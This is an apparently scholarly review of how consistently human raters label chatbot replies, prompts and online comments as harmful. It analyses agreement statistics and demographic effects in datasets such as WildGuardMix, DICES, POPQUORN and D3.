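| Rater A: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| Rater A: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Raw agreement is high because both raters called 879 replies safe. Many of these were presumably easy to judge, such as plain refusals or answers to ordinary questions. If rater B had called every reply safe, the two would still have agreed on 889 replies, or 85%. Of the 171 replies that at least one rater considered harmful, both raters called only 93 harmful, or 54%.

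Their disagreements also go mostly in one direction. Rater A flagged 68 replies that rater B called safe, while B flagged only 10 that A called safe. If these were random slips, equally likely in either direction, we would expect about 39 of each, and a split this uneven would almost never occur. Mishra and colleagues describe B as the stricter rater, even though B flagged fewer replies. They may mean that B set a higher bar for calling a reply harmful.

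Kappa could not have reached 1, because the two raters flagged different numbers of replies. Even if all 103 of B's harmful replies had been among A's 161, the two would have disagreed on 58 pairs and kappa would have been about 0.75. The different totals therefore account for most of the gap between 0.66 and a perfect score. Rater B may have flagged fewer replies because the raters have different values, or because B missed harmful passages deep in long replies. A single round of labels isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

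Either way, the difference matters to anyone using the labels to estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves. Rater A found a harmful rate of 15.3% in the sample, while rater B found 9.8% in the same sample. In the full corpus, the automated judge found a harmful rate of 3.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. If A had rated the Llama model and B the Qwen model, the Llama model could easily have had the higher rate.

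The Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 also makes the human agreement look better than it was, because it includes the automated judge. The judge marked 163 pairs as harmful, almost as many as rater A, and its Cohen's kappa was 0.825 with A and 0.667 with B. The kappa between the two people was about the same as the judge's with B. Mishra and colleagues consider Randolph's kappa more suitable for rare labels, and it was 0.87 for all three. But like raw agreement, it doesn't show that the raters differed in how many pairs they marked as harmful.

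The judge then labeled the full corpus. Its labels probably follow A's threshold more closely than B's, although no one had decided that A was right. The audited sample also seems to differ from the corpus. The judge labeled 15.5% of the audited replies harmful, compared with 3.66% of the full corpus, far too large a gap for a simple random sample. Raw agreement on the full corpus might well be higher than 92.57%, since more of its replies are plainly safe, and kappa might be lower.

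### Relabeling prompts from WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix for *AIMS*, a dataset about what users want from a chatbot. The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts. The prompts came from WildGuardMix's training set, where most labels were not human. Rao and colleagues had language models write most of the prompts to be harmful or harmless, and used GPT-4 to check and correct the labels. OpenAI's moderation tool supplied the labels for prompts from real users. The 72.5% therefore mainly measures agreement between people and software on prompts, not agreement among people on harmful replies.

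The prompts were also chosen to be harder than average. Ferrao and colleagues trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training data and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix, meaning that they used tricks such as role play to disguise or complicate a request. In one, the user has the chatbot play a sharpshooter in a dystopian future but only wants advice on aiming in a video game.

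Six university students with some training in language processing read each prompt, wrote a sentence on what the user wanted, and chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which the researchers later merged into two. The students couldn't see the original labels. They labeled 15.2% of all prompts harmful where WildGuardMix had labeled them safe, and 12.3% safe where it had labeled them harmful, so the original labels were not simply too lenient or too severe. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguised requests fool automated labelers more than people. But describing the user's intent before judging each prompt may have made the students more suspicious of disguises than an ordinary rater would be.

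People reading these prompts also disagreed with each other. On 225 prompts that at least two students labeled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 after the merge to two labels. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students gave the same label about 78% of the time, only slightly more than the 72.5% match with the original labels. The mostly automated label was therefore nearly as close to one student's judgment as another student's was. However, the two rates cover different sets of prompts, and prompts with many raters have more weight in the 78% figure, since six raters form 15 pairs and two form only one.

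Agreement might have been lower without some of the preparation. The students had practiced together on 30 prompts, and they could flag prompts that were nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label. The researchers discarded 11.4% of the original labels, mainly because of these flags. In an earlier check by Rao and colleagues on 500 training items not selected for difficulty, GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote of human raters 92% of the time for prompts and 82% for reply harm. The 72.5% figure therefore considerably understates how well human and automated labels agree on prompts in general.

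The students' labels may be slightly better for training than the original ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier trained on the students' labels scored 0.811 on other data, while the same kind of classifier trained on the original labels scored 0.800. This small difference is weak evidence that the students were right where they disagreed with WildGuardMix.

### How comparable are the figures?

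The highest agreement scores come from pairs of raters. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, studied what chatbots do when asked, for example, to translate a text about weapons. Two raters labeled 600 replies as harmful or not and reached an alpha of 0.89 before discussing their disagreements. The final labels no longer show these disagreements.

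The raters also labeled 400 harmful texts that the researchers had used as input, with an alpha of 0.90. This figure is odd because OpenAI's moderation tool had already selected the texts as harmful, and the raters called all 400 harmful after their discussion. If they had initially differed on one text and called the other 399 harmful, alpha for a yes-or-no label would have been zero. To reach 0.90, they would have had to agree at first that several texts were harmless and then change their minds. The score may instead include agreement on the ten categories of harm, in which case it doesn't measure agreement on whether a text is harmful.

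In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), 18 bilingual raters labeled a sample of 3,000 replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Kappa was 0.67 on a subset that more than one person labeled. The four labels make this task different from a yes-or-no judgment of harm. Agreement on refusals, which tends to be high, counts toward the score, and disagreement over whether a reply is "ambiguous" or "unsafe" lowers it.

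| Source | What raters judged | Answers | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies | More harmful, or more helpful | Crowd workers and researchers | 63% (raw) |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Replies to one prompt | Ranking by harmlessness | Crowd workers | 61% (raw) |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Whole exchange | Safe or unsafe | Crowd workers, 3.34 per exchange | 82% (raw) |
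| Rao and colleagues | Prompt | Harmful or not | 3 screened crowd workers | 0.55 (Fleiss) |
| Rao and colleagues | Reply | Harmful or not | 3 screened crowd workers | 0.50 (Fleiss) |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Difficult prompt | Four levels merged into two | 2 or more of 6 students | 0.55 (Cohen) |
| Mishra and colleagues | Reply | Complies with malicious intent or not | 2 people | 0.66 (Cohen) |
| Chu and colleagues | Reply | Harmful or not | 2 people | 0.89 (alpha) |
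| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Reply | Safe, unsafe, refusal, ambiguous | Subset of 18 people | 0.67 (kappa) |

The table's four results for single replies are the closest to each other, but even these use different definitions. A reply that repeats an ethnic stereotype in friendly language may count as harmful for Rao and colleagues, but for Mishra and colleagues it does so only if it also complies with a malicious request. Some raters may also have let a shocking prompt influence them, despite instructions to judge only the reply.

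The small number of raters is a bigger problem than the number of replies. For the two people in the October 2026 corpus, a simple 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.66 runs from about 0.59 to 0.74. That range allows for a different sample of replies, but not a different pair of raters. In the one-day Twitter study, kappa varied widely between teams with the same codebook, although the language of the tweets also differed. A single pair who worked closely together could be just as untypical for chatbot replies. DICES has dozens of raters per conversation, so it can better show how much the choice of raters matters. The 0.89 from Chu and colleagues shows that two people can apply a shared idea of harm very consistently, but not that two others would apply the same idea if given only the written instructions.

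## What did the DICES dataset find about raters from different groups?

In DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that Google Research released in 2023, White men were especially likely to rate replies as safe, and older raters reported harm less often than younger ones. But raters of the same race, gender, age and education also differed widely, and many comparisons between groups are based on fewer than 20 people.

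### How Google built the dataset

The conversations in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into giving unsafe replies. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. LaMDA's replies are often short and chatty, unlike those of current models, so we can't learn much from DICES about how often today's chatbots give unsafe replies. It's more useful for comparing how different people judge the same reply.

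The smaller part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, and every one of them rated every conversation. They planned to have ten people in each of 12 groups, combining three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) with four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). After the rating, they removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were less evenly spread across the groups than planned. Forty-nine were Gen Z but only 27 were Gen X or older, and 13 described themselves as multiracial. Specialists at Google also labeled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of cases.

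The larger part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. It had 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the US, and the team removed 13 of them. Each rater saw only some of the conversations. DICES-350 is therefore better for comparing groups within one country, because a difference between two groups in it can't come from their having rated different conversations.

Papers about DICES give different rater counts, mainly because they exclude different people or combine different parts of the data. Aroyo and colleagues report results for the 104 raters they kept in DICES-350. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, kept 112 of the original 123. They were more cautious about discarding genuine disagreement, so they removed only the 11 people who had differed from the majority label over 80% of the time. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality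 in Conversational AI Safety*, combined both parts of the dataset, excluded 31 people and analyzed 252. That is 12 fewer than the sum of the 160 raters left in DICES-990 and the 104 left in DICES-350, possibly because some people rated in more than one round.

### One "yes" makes a reply unsafe

DICES-350 raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as promoting a product or raising a polarizing topic. Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers about a reply into one overall label. The label is unsafe if any answer is "yes", unsure if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if all 16 answers are "no". Of the 36,400 labels from the 104 raters, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

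This rule makes "unsafe" a very broad label. Movva and colleagues report that when a user with a cough asked whether to use ice or heat, the chatbot recommended tea, and 63% of raters called the reply unsafe. When a user admitted cheating on his wife, the chatbot advised "open and honest communication", and 77% called that unsafe. Raters generally seem to have treated any advice on health, law, money or relationships as a risk, even when it looked harmless.

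The rule also magnifies small mistakes. If a rater had an independent 1% chance of wrongly clicking "yes" on each question, about 15% of safe replies would get an unsafe label. The rule hides some disagreement too, because two raters match even if they chose "unsafe" for different reasons. One user asked whether siblings can marry, and the chatbot replied that it didn't consider this incest. Of the raters, 78% called the reply unsafe but only 61% said it was harmful, so at least 17% objected only on other grounds, such as misinformation.

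Agreement on the overall label was low. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.16 and 0.19 within each age group and each gender, far below the 0.50 to 0.67 in most of the earlier studies of single chatbot replies. Given the shares of safe, unsafe and unsure labels above, an alpha of 0.17 means that two raters gave the same label about 56% of the time, compared with about 47% expected by chance. Raters in the other studies had narrower questions, and many of them had passed a screening test or trained together, so the low score doesn't show that this crowd was unusually careless.

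### Agreement within racial and ethnic groups

Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups using three measures. The first was alpha. The second, plurality size, is the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, averaged over all conversations. The third, negentropy, is based on entropy and rises as answers become less evenly spread. With three possible answers, it is 0 when they are equally common and about 1.10 when everyone agrees. The exact scores come from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*.

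| Group | Raters | Alpha | Plurality size | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.705 | 0.411 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.661 | 0.355 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.675 | 0.368 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.744 | 0.498 |

Latine raters agree most by alpha. White raters agree most by plurality size and negentropy, although their alpha is tied for the lowest. This is probably mainly because White raters, especially White men, chose "safe" so often. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole pool. When raters favor one answer, more of their ratings match by chance. Plurality size and negentropy count those matches as agreement, while alpha corrects for them.

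A White rater's answer was easier to guess from other White raters' answers because it was so often "safe". But White raters did not agree especially well on which replies were unsafe.

Group size also affects plurality size and negentropy, so each group has to be compared with random groups of the same size. Among four raters with three possible answers, at least two must match, so plurality size can't fall below 0.5. In a large group it can fall to about a third. The four multiracial women in DICES-350 had a negentropy of 0.470, which was higher than the 0.441 for 16 Black women but unusually low for a group of four.

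### GRASP: agreement inside and outside a group

*GRASP* does exactly this. Prabhakaran and colleagues start with alpha inside a group. They then calculate a similar chance-corrected score, called cross-replication reliability, for pairs made up of one rater inside the group and one outside it. Dividing the first score by the second gives the group association index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement inside the group}}{\text{agreement with everyone else}}$$

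A ratio above 1 means that members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders, which suggests a shared view. A ratio below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, so something other than the group's defining characteristic divides these raters. Latine raters had an alpha of 0.215 among themselves and a score of 0.189 with everyone else, for a ratio of 1.14.

A ratio like this could easily arise by luck in a group of 22. Standard significance tests don't work here, because they treat ratings as independent and each rater contributed 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. They kept each person's 350 ratings together but randomly shuffled the demographic profiles (race, gender and age) among the raters. They then recalculated the score for the "Latine" group, now made up of 22 random raters, and repeated this many times. If only a few of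 the random groups had a score as extreme as the real one, the real score was unlikely to be luck.

The table lists every group with at least one significant result on these scores. One asterisk means the result is significant at the 5% level, and two mean it remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms when researchers run many tests.

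| Group | Raters | Alpha inside | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215* | 0.189* | 1.14* |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159* | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218* | 0.173 | 1.26** |
| White women | 16 | 0.114* | 0.152* | 0.75* |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238* | 0.199** | 1.20* |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213* | 0.188 | 1.13* |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073* | 0.134* | 0.54* |

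Only two results in this table remain significant after the correction: the ratio for White men, and the unusually high agreement between Latine women and everyone else. The score for Asian women is strikingly low but not significant after the correction. No age group or gender has a significant result.

Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis with plurality size, negentropy and their cross-group versions. Three more results for White men survived the correction, as did one for White raters as a whole, which compared their majority labels with everyone else's. The two sets of labels had an alpha of 0.55, while the same comparison gave 0.74 to 0.80 for Asian, Black and Latine raters. If about 70% of the majority labels were "safe", the two sets would have differed on nearly one conversation in five. A mostly White rater pool would therefore have produced noticeably different majority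 labels.

The DICES analysis contains 140 scores, seven for each of 20 groups. Of these, 32 are significant before the correction and six after it. About 14 would be significant before the correction even if group membership had no effect, because the test uses a 5% threshold for unusually high scores and another 5% for unusually low ones. The scores also overlap, so the 32 are not separate pieces of evidence. There is probably a real pattern, but any single result with one asterisk is weak evidence.

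The researchers also use the highest ratio on each dimension as a guide to recruiting. It is 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race and 1.26 for race combined with gender, so they suggest that diversity of race and gender matters most for this task. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the highest of ten ratios from small groups will tend to exceed the higher of two ratios from groups of about 50, even when all the differences are random.

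A group can differ from others even when its result is not significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied the method to D3, a set of social media comments that 4,309 people from eight world regions rated for offensiveness. In D3, the ratio for raters aged 18 to 30 was only 1.07, but it remained significant after the correction. In DICES, the ratio for Latine raters was 1.14 but was not significant after the correction, most likely because the pool of raters was much smaller.

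### How often each group reports harm

Agreement scores don't directly show which group reports more harm. If younger raters flagged many more replies than older ones, agreement could still be equally high within both groups. Homan and colleagues studied the reporting rate. In one of their examples, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 23 were Black and 25 were White, and 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. This is only one of hundreds of conversations, though, and the researchers presumably chose it because the gap was large.

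To find out whether such gaps hold generally, Homan and colleagues used Bayesian multilevel models. The idea is that each rater perceives a certain amount of risk in each reply:

$$\text{risk}_{ij} = \text{group effects} + \text{rater}_i + \text{conversation}_j + \text{random error}$$

A rater says "safe" when the risk is below a first threshold, "unsafe" when it is above a second, and "unsure" when it is in between. The rater term measures how readily a person sees harm, and the conversation term measures how harmful the reply seems to people in general. The group effects are the average amounts that race, gender, age and education add. Separating these terms keeps one very strict rater with hundreds of ratings from making their whole group look strict.

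The data came from three rounds of rating, which produced 101,286 overall labels. In the first two rounds, partly overlapping pools of 96 people rated the 990 conversations, and in the third, 104 people rated the 350. The table shows the results of the simpler model, which estimates each characteristic separately. Values above 1 mean that a group reported more harm than the comparison group.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
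|---|---|---|
| South Asian vs. White | 3.08 | 2.17–4.39 |
| Indigenous vs. White | 2.27 | 1.24–4.23 |
| Latine vs. White | 1.28 | 0.89–1.86 |
| Black vs. White | 1.14 | 0.78–1.70 |
| East Asian vs. White | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Women vs. men | 1.25 | 0.98–1.59 |
| Older vs. younger | 0.67 | 0.61–0.74 |

These figures are exponentials of the group effects. Homan and colleagues call them odds ratios, which would be correct for a logistic model, but they fitted a probit model. The direction and order of the effects are still clear, but their size is easier to judge from probabilities, which can be calculated from the model's coefficients.

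Age has the most certain effect. Among White men with a college degree, the chance of labelling a typical third-round conversation "unsafe" is, by a rough calculation, 27% for Gen Z, 13% for millennials and 11% for Gen X or older. One passage in the paper mistakenly states that "safe" ratings fall with age, but the estimates and the paper's discussion both indicate that younger raters report more harm. *GRASP* found nothing significant for age, but this doesn't contradict the result because it tested whether people of the same age agree with each other. The average pattern doesn't hold for every conversation. In the lynching example, 67% of the oldest group called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z.

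In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, the intervals for South Asian, Indigenous and East Asian raters all exclude 1, which suggests that ratings differ by race. Homan and colleagues write that ratings don't clearly vary with race alone and that differences appear only in combination with other characteristics. But they base this claim on their more complex model, where the effect listed for each racial group applies only to college-educated men in the first round and so is not an overall effect of race.

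In the more complex model, the effects of gender, age and education can differ by race, and gender seems to have a different effect among East Asian raters. For a typical third-round conversation and college-educated millennials, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating is 18% for White women and 13% for White men, but 22% for East Asian women and 41% for East Asian men. The paper says that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but this misreads the estimate of 0.465, which describes how the gap between women and men differs between the two racial groups. The estimate's interval runs from 0.23 to 0.93, so the difference could be large or quite small.

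The finding for South Asian women is less certain. The same calculation gives 85% for them and 63% for South Asian men, a larger gap than between White women and men. But the interval for that difference runs from 0.87 to 2.83, which includes no difference. The effect of age also varied by race. In a version of the model for conversations whose severity experts had rated, older White raters reported much less harm than younger ones, but age made almost no difference among East Asian raters.

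The estimated chance that a South Asian rater calls a conversation unsafe rises from 11% in the first round to 63% in the third, while for White raters it rises only from 7% to 13%. The third round contained more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of color may be more sensitive to severe content. However, the model has no term for country, and the first round included raters in India while the third included only raters in the US. Many of the South Asian raters in the two rounds were therefore probably different people living in different countries.

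A more direct test uses the 656 conversations that experts rated for severity, from benign to extreme. Indigenous raters' chance of reporting harm rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. The difference is statistically credible, with an estimate of 1.25 and an interval from 1.03 to 1.53. The intervals for South Asian, Latine and Black raters all include 1, so the general claim about raters of color has little support. The paper also highlights an effect of education among Indigenous raters, with an estimate of 3.12 for those who had not gone beyond high school. But the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters in total.

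Allowing for all these combinations also barely improved the model's predictions. The simpler and more complex models both account for about 60% of the variation when the terms for individual raters and conversations are included.

### Differences between people in the same group

In the complex model, the term for individual raters has a standard deviation of about 0.81 on the risk scale after accounting for race, gender, age and education, compared with about 0.85 in the model without these characteristics. The comparison is rough because the model without demographics also includes people who did not report their race, but demographics clearly leave most of the variation between raters unexplained.

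The White, college-educated, millennial man described above has a 13% chance of calling a typical third-round conversation unsafe. A man with the same profile who is one standard deviation readier to see harm has a 37% chance, and one who is a standard deviation less ready has a chance of under 3%. The gap between these last two men is more than twice as wide as the gap between Gen Z and the oldest group.

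The rater term describes a tendency that persists across many conversations. Momentary slips can't explain it because they would mostly cancel out. It could still reflect more than a rater's values. Someone who considers every piece of medical advice dangerous will have a high rater term, but so will someone who misunderstood a question and kept answering it the same wrong way.

Movva and colleagues found similar variation by a different method. They counted "unsure" as safe and calculated the correlation between each person's labels and the share of all raters who called a reply unsafe. The median correlation was 0.51, and half of the raters fell between 0.44 and 0.58. For the average of three random raters, it was 0.72. When they split the 112 raters into two random halves, the average labels of the two halves had a correlation of 0.95. As with the German tweets about refugees, large groups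 could agree on which items were worse even though individuals often disagreed.

They then looked at variation within groups, using GPT-4's safety ratings as a fixed point of comparison. Across the whole pool, the correlations between each rater's labels and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107. Among raters of the same race and gender, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 for Latine women to 0.132 for Asian men, and in many groups it was larger than in the whole pool. If race and gender explained much of the variation, it should have been smaller within groups. These correlations measure how closely raters match GPT-4, not how often they report harm, so they are only indirect evidence about raters' attitudes. But together with the large rater term, they suggest that group averages are a poor guide to individual raters.

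None of the ten combinations of race and gender matched GPT-4 significantly more or less than random groups of the same size. Movva and colleagues don't conclude from this that the groups were alike. For Latine women, random groups of 12 had correlations with GPT-4 from 0.44 to 0.64, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

### Small groups and broad categories

The number of ratings in DICES can make comparisons between groups look more precise than they are. DICES-350 has 36,400 ratings, but a comparison of White men with other raters depends on nine White men. Adding more conversations would not fix this, because a few unusual people among the nine can still shift the group's score. The other combinations of race and gender have between 4 and 16 people. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of race and age because some of those groups were too small.

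The categories are also broad. DICES-350 has a single Asian group, although the demographic survey asked separately about East or Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent. In the simpler model from Homan and colleagues, South Asian raters reported the most harm of any group in the table and East Asian raters the least. The 21 Asian raters in DICES-350 probably included both, which could partly explain why they agreed so little with each other. The Indigenous category is even broader, combining American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous people from Mexico.

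The two parts of DICES contain 1,340 conversations, all of which people wrote to provoke a single chatbot. About 22% of those in DICES-350 concern race, and 14% concern politics. Differences between racial groups might be smaller in a sample of everyday requests, where fewer replies concern race. They may also extend beyond text, since *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of AI-generated images, found that demographic differences in how people perceive harm depend on the context.

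The most important limitation is that each rater labeled each conversation only once. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. A difference in values or experience is a natural explanation when 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters object to a joke about a lynching tree, but it is much harder to explain why some raters in every group objected to a conversation that mentioned a cup of tea.

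## How much do rater demographics explain in toxicity corpora?

In most toxicity corpora, people of different races, genders, ages and education levels give slightly different ratings on average. But these characteristics barely help predict how a particular person will label a comment. Beliefs and past experience seem to explain more, although fewer studies measure them. Some of these corpora have far more raters than DICES, over 17,000 in one case, so they can show differences too small to detect in a pool of about 100 people.

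### Average gaps and individual labels

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups label the same 100 comments. Raters in group A call 30 comments toxic on average, and raters in group B call 33 toxic. Within each group, the standard deviation across raters is 10 comments. With this many raters, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9 comments.

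But the gap says little about any one person. A randomly chosen member of group B calls more comments toxic than a randomly chosen member of group A only about 58% of the time. If we had to guess how many comments a stranger would call toxic, our typical error would be 10.1 comments without knowing the person's group and 10.0 with it. The share of the variation between raters that group membership explains is

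$$\text{share explained} = \frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{1 + d^2\,p(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation within groups (0.3 here) and $p$ is the share of raters who belong to one of the groups (0.5 here). The result is about 2%.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) calculated how well each of 1,481 people who rated tweets as positive or negative in tone matched the majority label. The average kappa was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27, so a random White rater would match the majority better than a random Black rater only about 55% of the time. The paper reports the gap as statistically significant, but its test implies about 2,390 observations, far more than the 1,481 raters, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

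### Three pools of raters, one set of comments

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, researchers at Google and Jigsaw had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. The researchers chose the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

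The table shows each pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, divided by the control pool's odds. The paper reports the inverse of these ratios. All except the 1.01 are statistically significant.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

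Most of these differences are tiny. If a control rater had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ rater would have a chance of just under 21%. The ratios for threats are larger, but threats are rare. If control raters saw threats in 1% of comments, African American raters would see them in about 1.4%.

The regression had no separate effect for each rater, so its narrow error margins reflect the large number of ratings more than the number of people, and a few unusual raters could account for some of the small differences. All raters were aged 18 to 35 and had passed a screening test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it may still have made the pools more alike. Another reason for the small ratios is that they cover all 25,500 comments, only a third of which were chosen for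 mentioning a given group, so a larger gap on comments about the rater's own group could partly disappear in the average.

The pools differed more on individual comments. On a four-point scale, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools were at least one point apart on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. But each comment's average came from only five ratings per pool. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two sets of five people from the same pool would differ this much by chance on more than a tenth of comments. The paper doesn't compare two halves of one pool, so we can't tell how much of the 12% comes from identity.

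Of the comments with these large differences, 71% mentioned identity groups, only slightly more than the two thirds of all comments that did. The share was about half for comments on which the pools had identical averages. The targeted groups also did not always see more harm. The control pool's average was on the toxic side of the scale for 7.2% of the comments with large differences, and the African American pool's for 4.5%.

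### Race, gender, age and education in a US sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced *POPQUORN*, a dataset whose raters match the US population by sex, age and race. For its offensiveness task, 262 people rated 50 Reddit comments each, from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each, and alpha was 0.29.

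The researchers then estimated how much each demographic characteristic raised or lowered ratings of the same comment. Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher than White raters and 0.18 points higher than Asian raters, while Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower than Asian raters. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels. Nonbinary raters scored comments 0.24 points lower than men.

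Compared with raters aged 18 to 25, those aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher, and those over 65 scored them 0.12 points higher. In DICES, by contrast, younger raters reported more harm. The difference may be because swearing on Reddit bothers older people more, while the DICES questions covered many other things, such as bad advice and bias. The direction of the gender gap also varies across datasets. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, women rated the Wikipedia comments as less toxic than men did.

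The model, like the regression in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had no separate effect for each rater, so the gaps are probably less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest, especially for groups with few members.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an earlier set of scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for the average of the White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They suggest that White people probably produced most of the original scores, but a simpler explanation is that the average for White raters is much less noisy because it combines more ratings. In a representative sample, nine ratings of a comment would include six or seven from White people and about one from a Black person. With an alpha of 0.29, a rough calculation suggests that this difference alone would lower the correlation from 0.66 to about 0.42.

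### Beliefs about race and free speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked raters about their beliefs as well as their identities. In the larger of two studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions on topics such as free speech, the harm done by hate speech, and racism. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing. Another five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The last five contained swear words but no slurs.

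The table shows how raters' characteristics were related to their average offensiveness ratings for the five anti-Black posts. The last column is calculated by squaring the published correlations ($r$) and applying the formula above to the published gaps between groups ($d$).

| Characteristic | Effect | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
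| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Black compared with White raters | d = 0.30 | 1% |

The beliefs overlap, so the percentages can't be added up. Race explains so little partly because only 13% of the raters were Black, but even with equal numbers it would explain about 2%. Both groups found the posts offensive, with Black raters giving them an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59. Ratings varied much more within each group than the gap between these averages.

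This comparison may favor the racism scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities, because several of the posts express those views. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive, so the scale and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. But conservative politics, a less direct measure of that opinion, also explains far more than race or gender.

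In the smaller study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Each post had six raters: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black people. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but the relationship was weaker, and race had no significant effect. Sap and colleagues used only one question per belief in this study, which makes the measures less reliable.

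The effect of a belief also depends on the post. Conservative raters found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but they found swearing more offensive. In the smaller study, they also rated posts in African American English as more offensive. If a corpus contains all three kinds of post, these differences can cancel out, so conservatives and liberals may give similar ratings on average while disagreeing about many individual posts. The researchers expected Black and White raters to differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, but there was no significant difference.

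### Raters from eight world regions

Both of these studies used only American raters. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset called D3 in *GRASP*, which had 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The raters then filled out a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority.

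Raters agreed little with people from their own region, and only slightly more than with people from elsewhere. Alpha within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and the corresponding score across regions from 0.09 to 0.11. The largest relative difference was in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with others. This difference and those for North America and Western Europe remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All the scores are probably lower than they would be for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half of the items from comments that had divided earlier raters.

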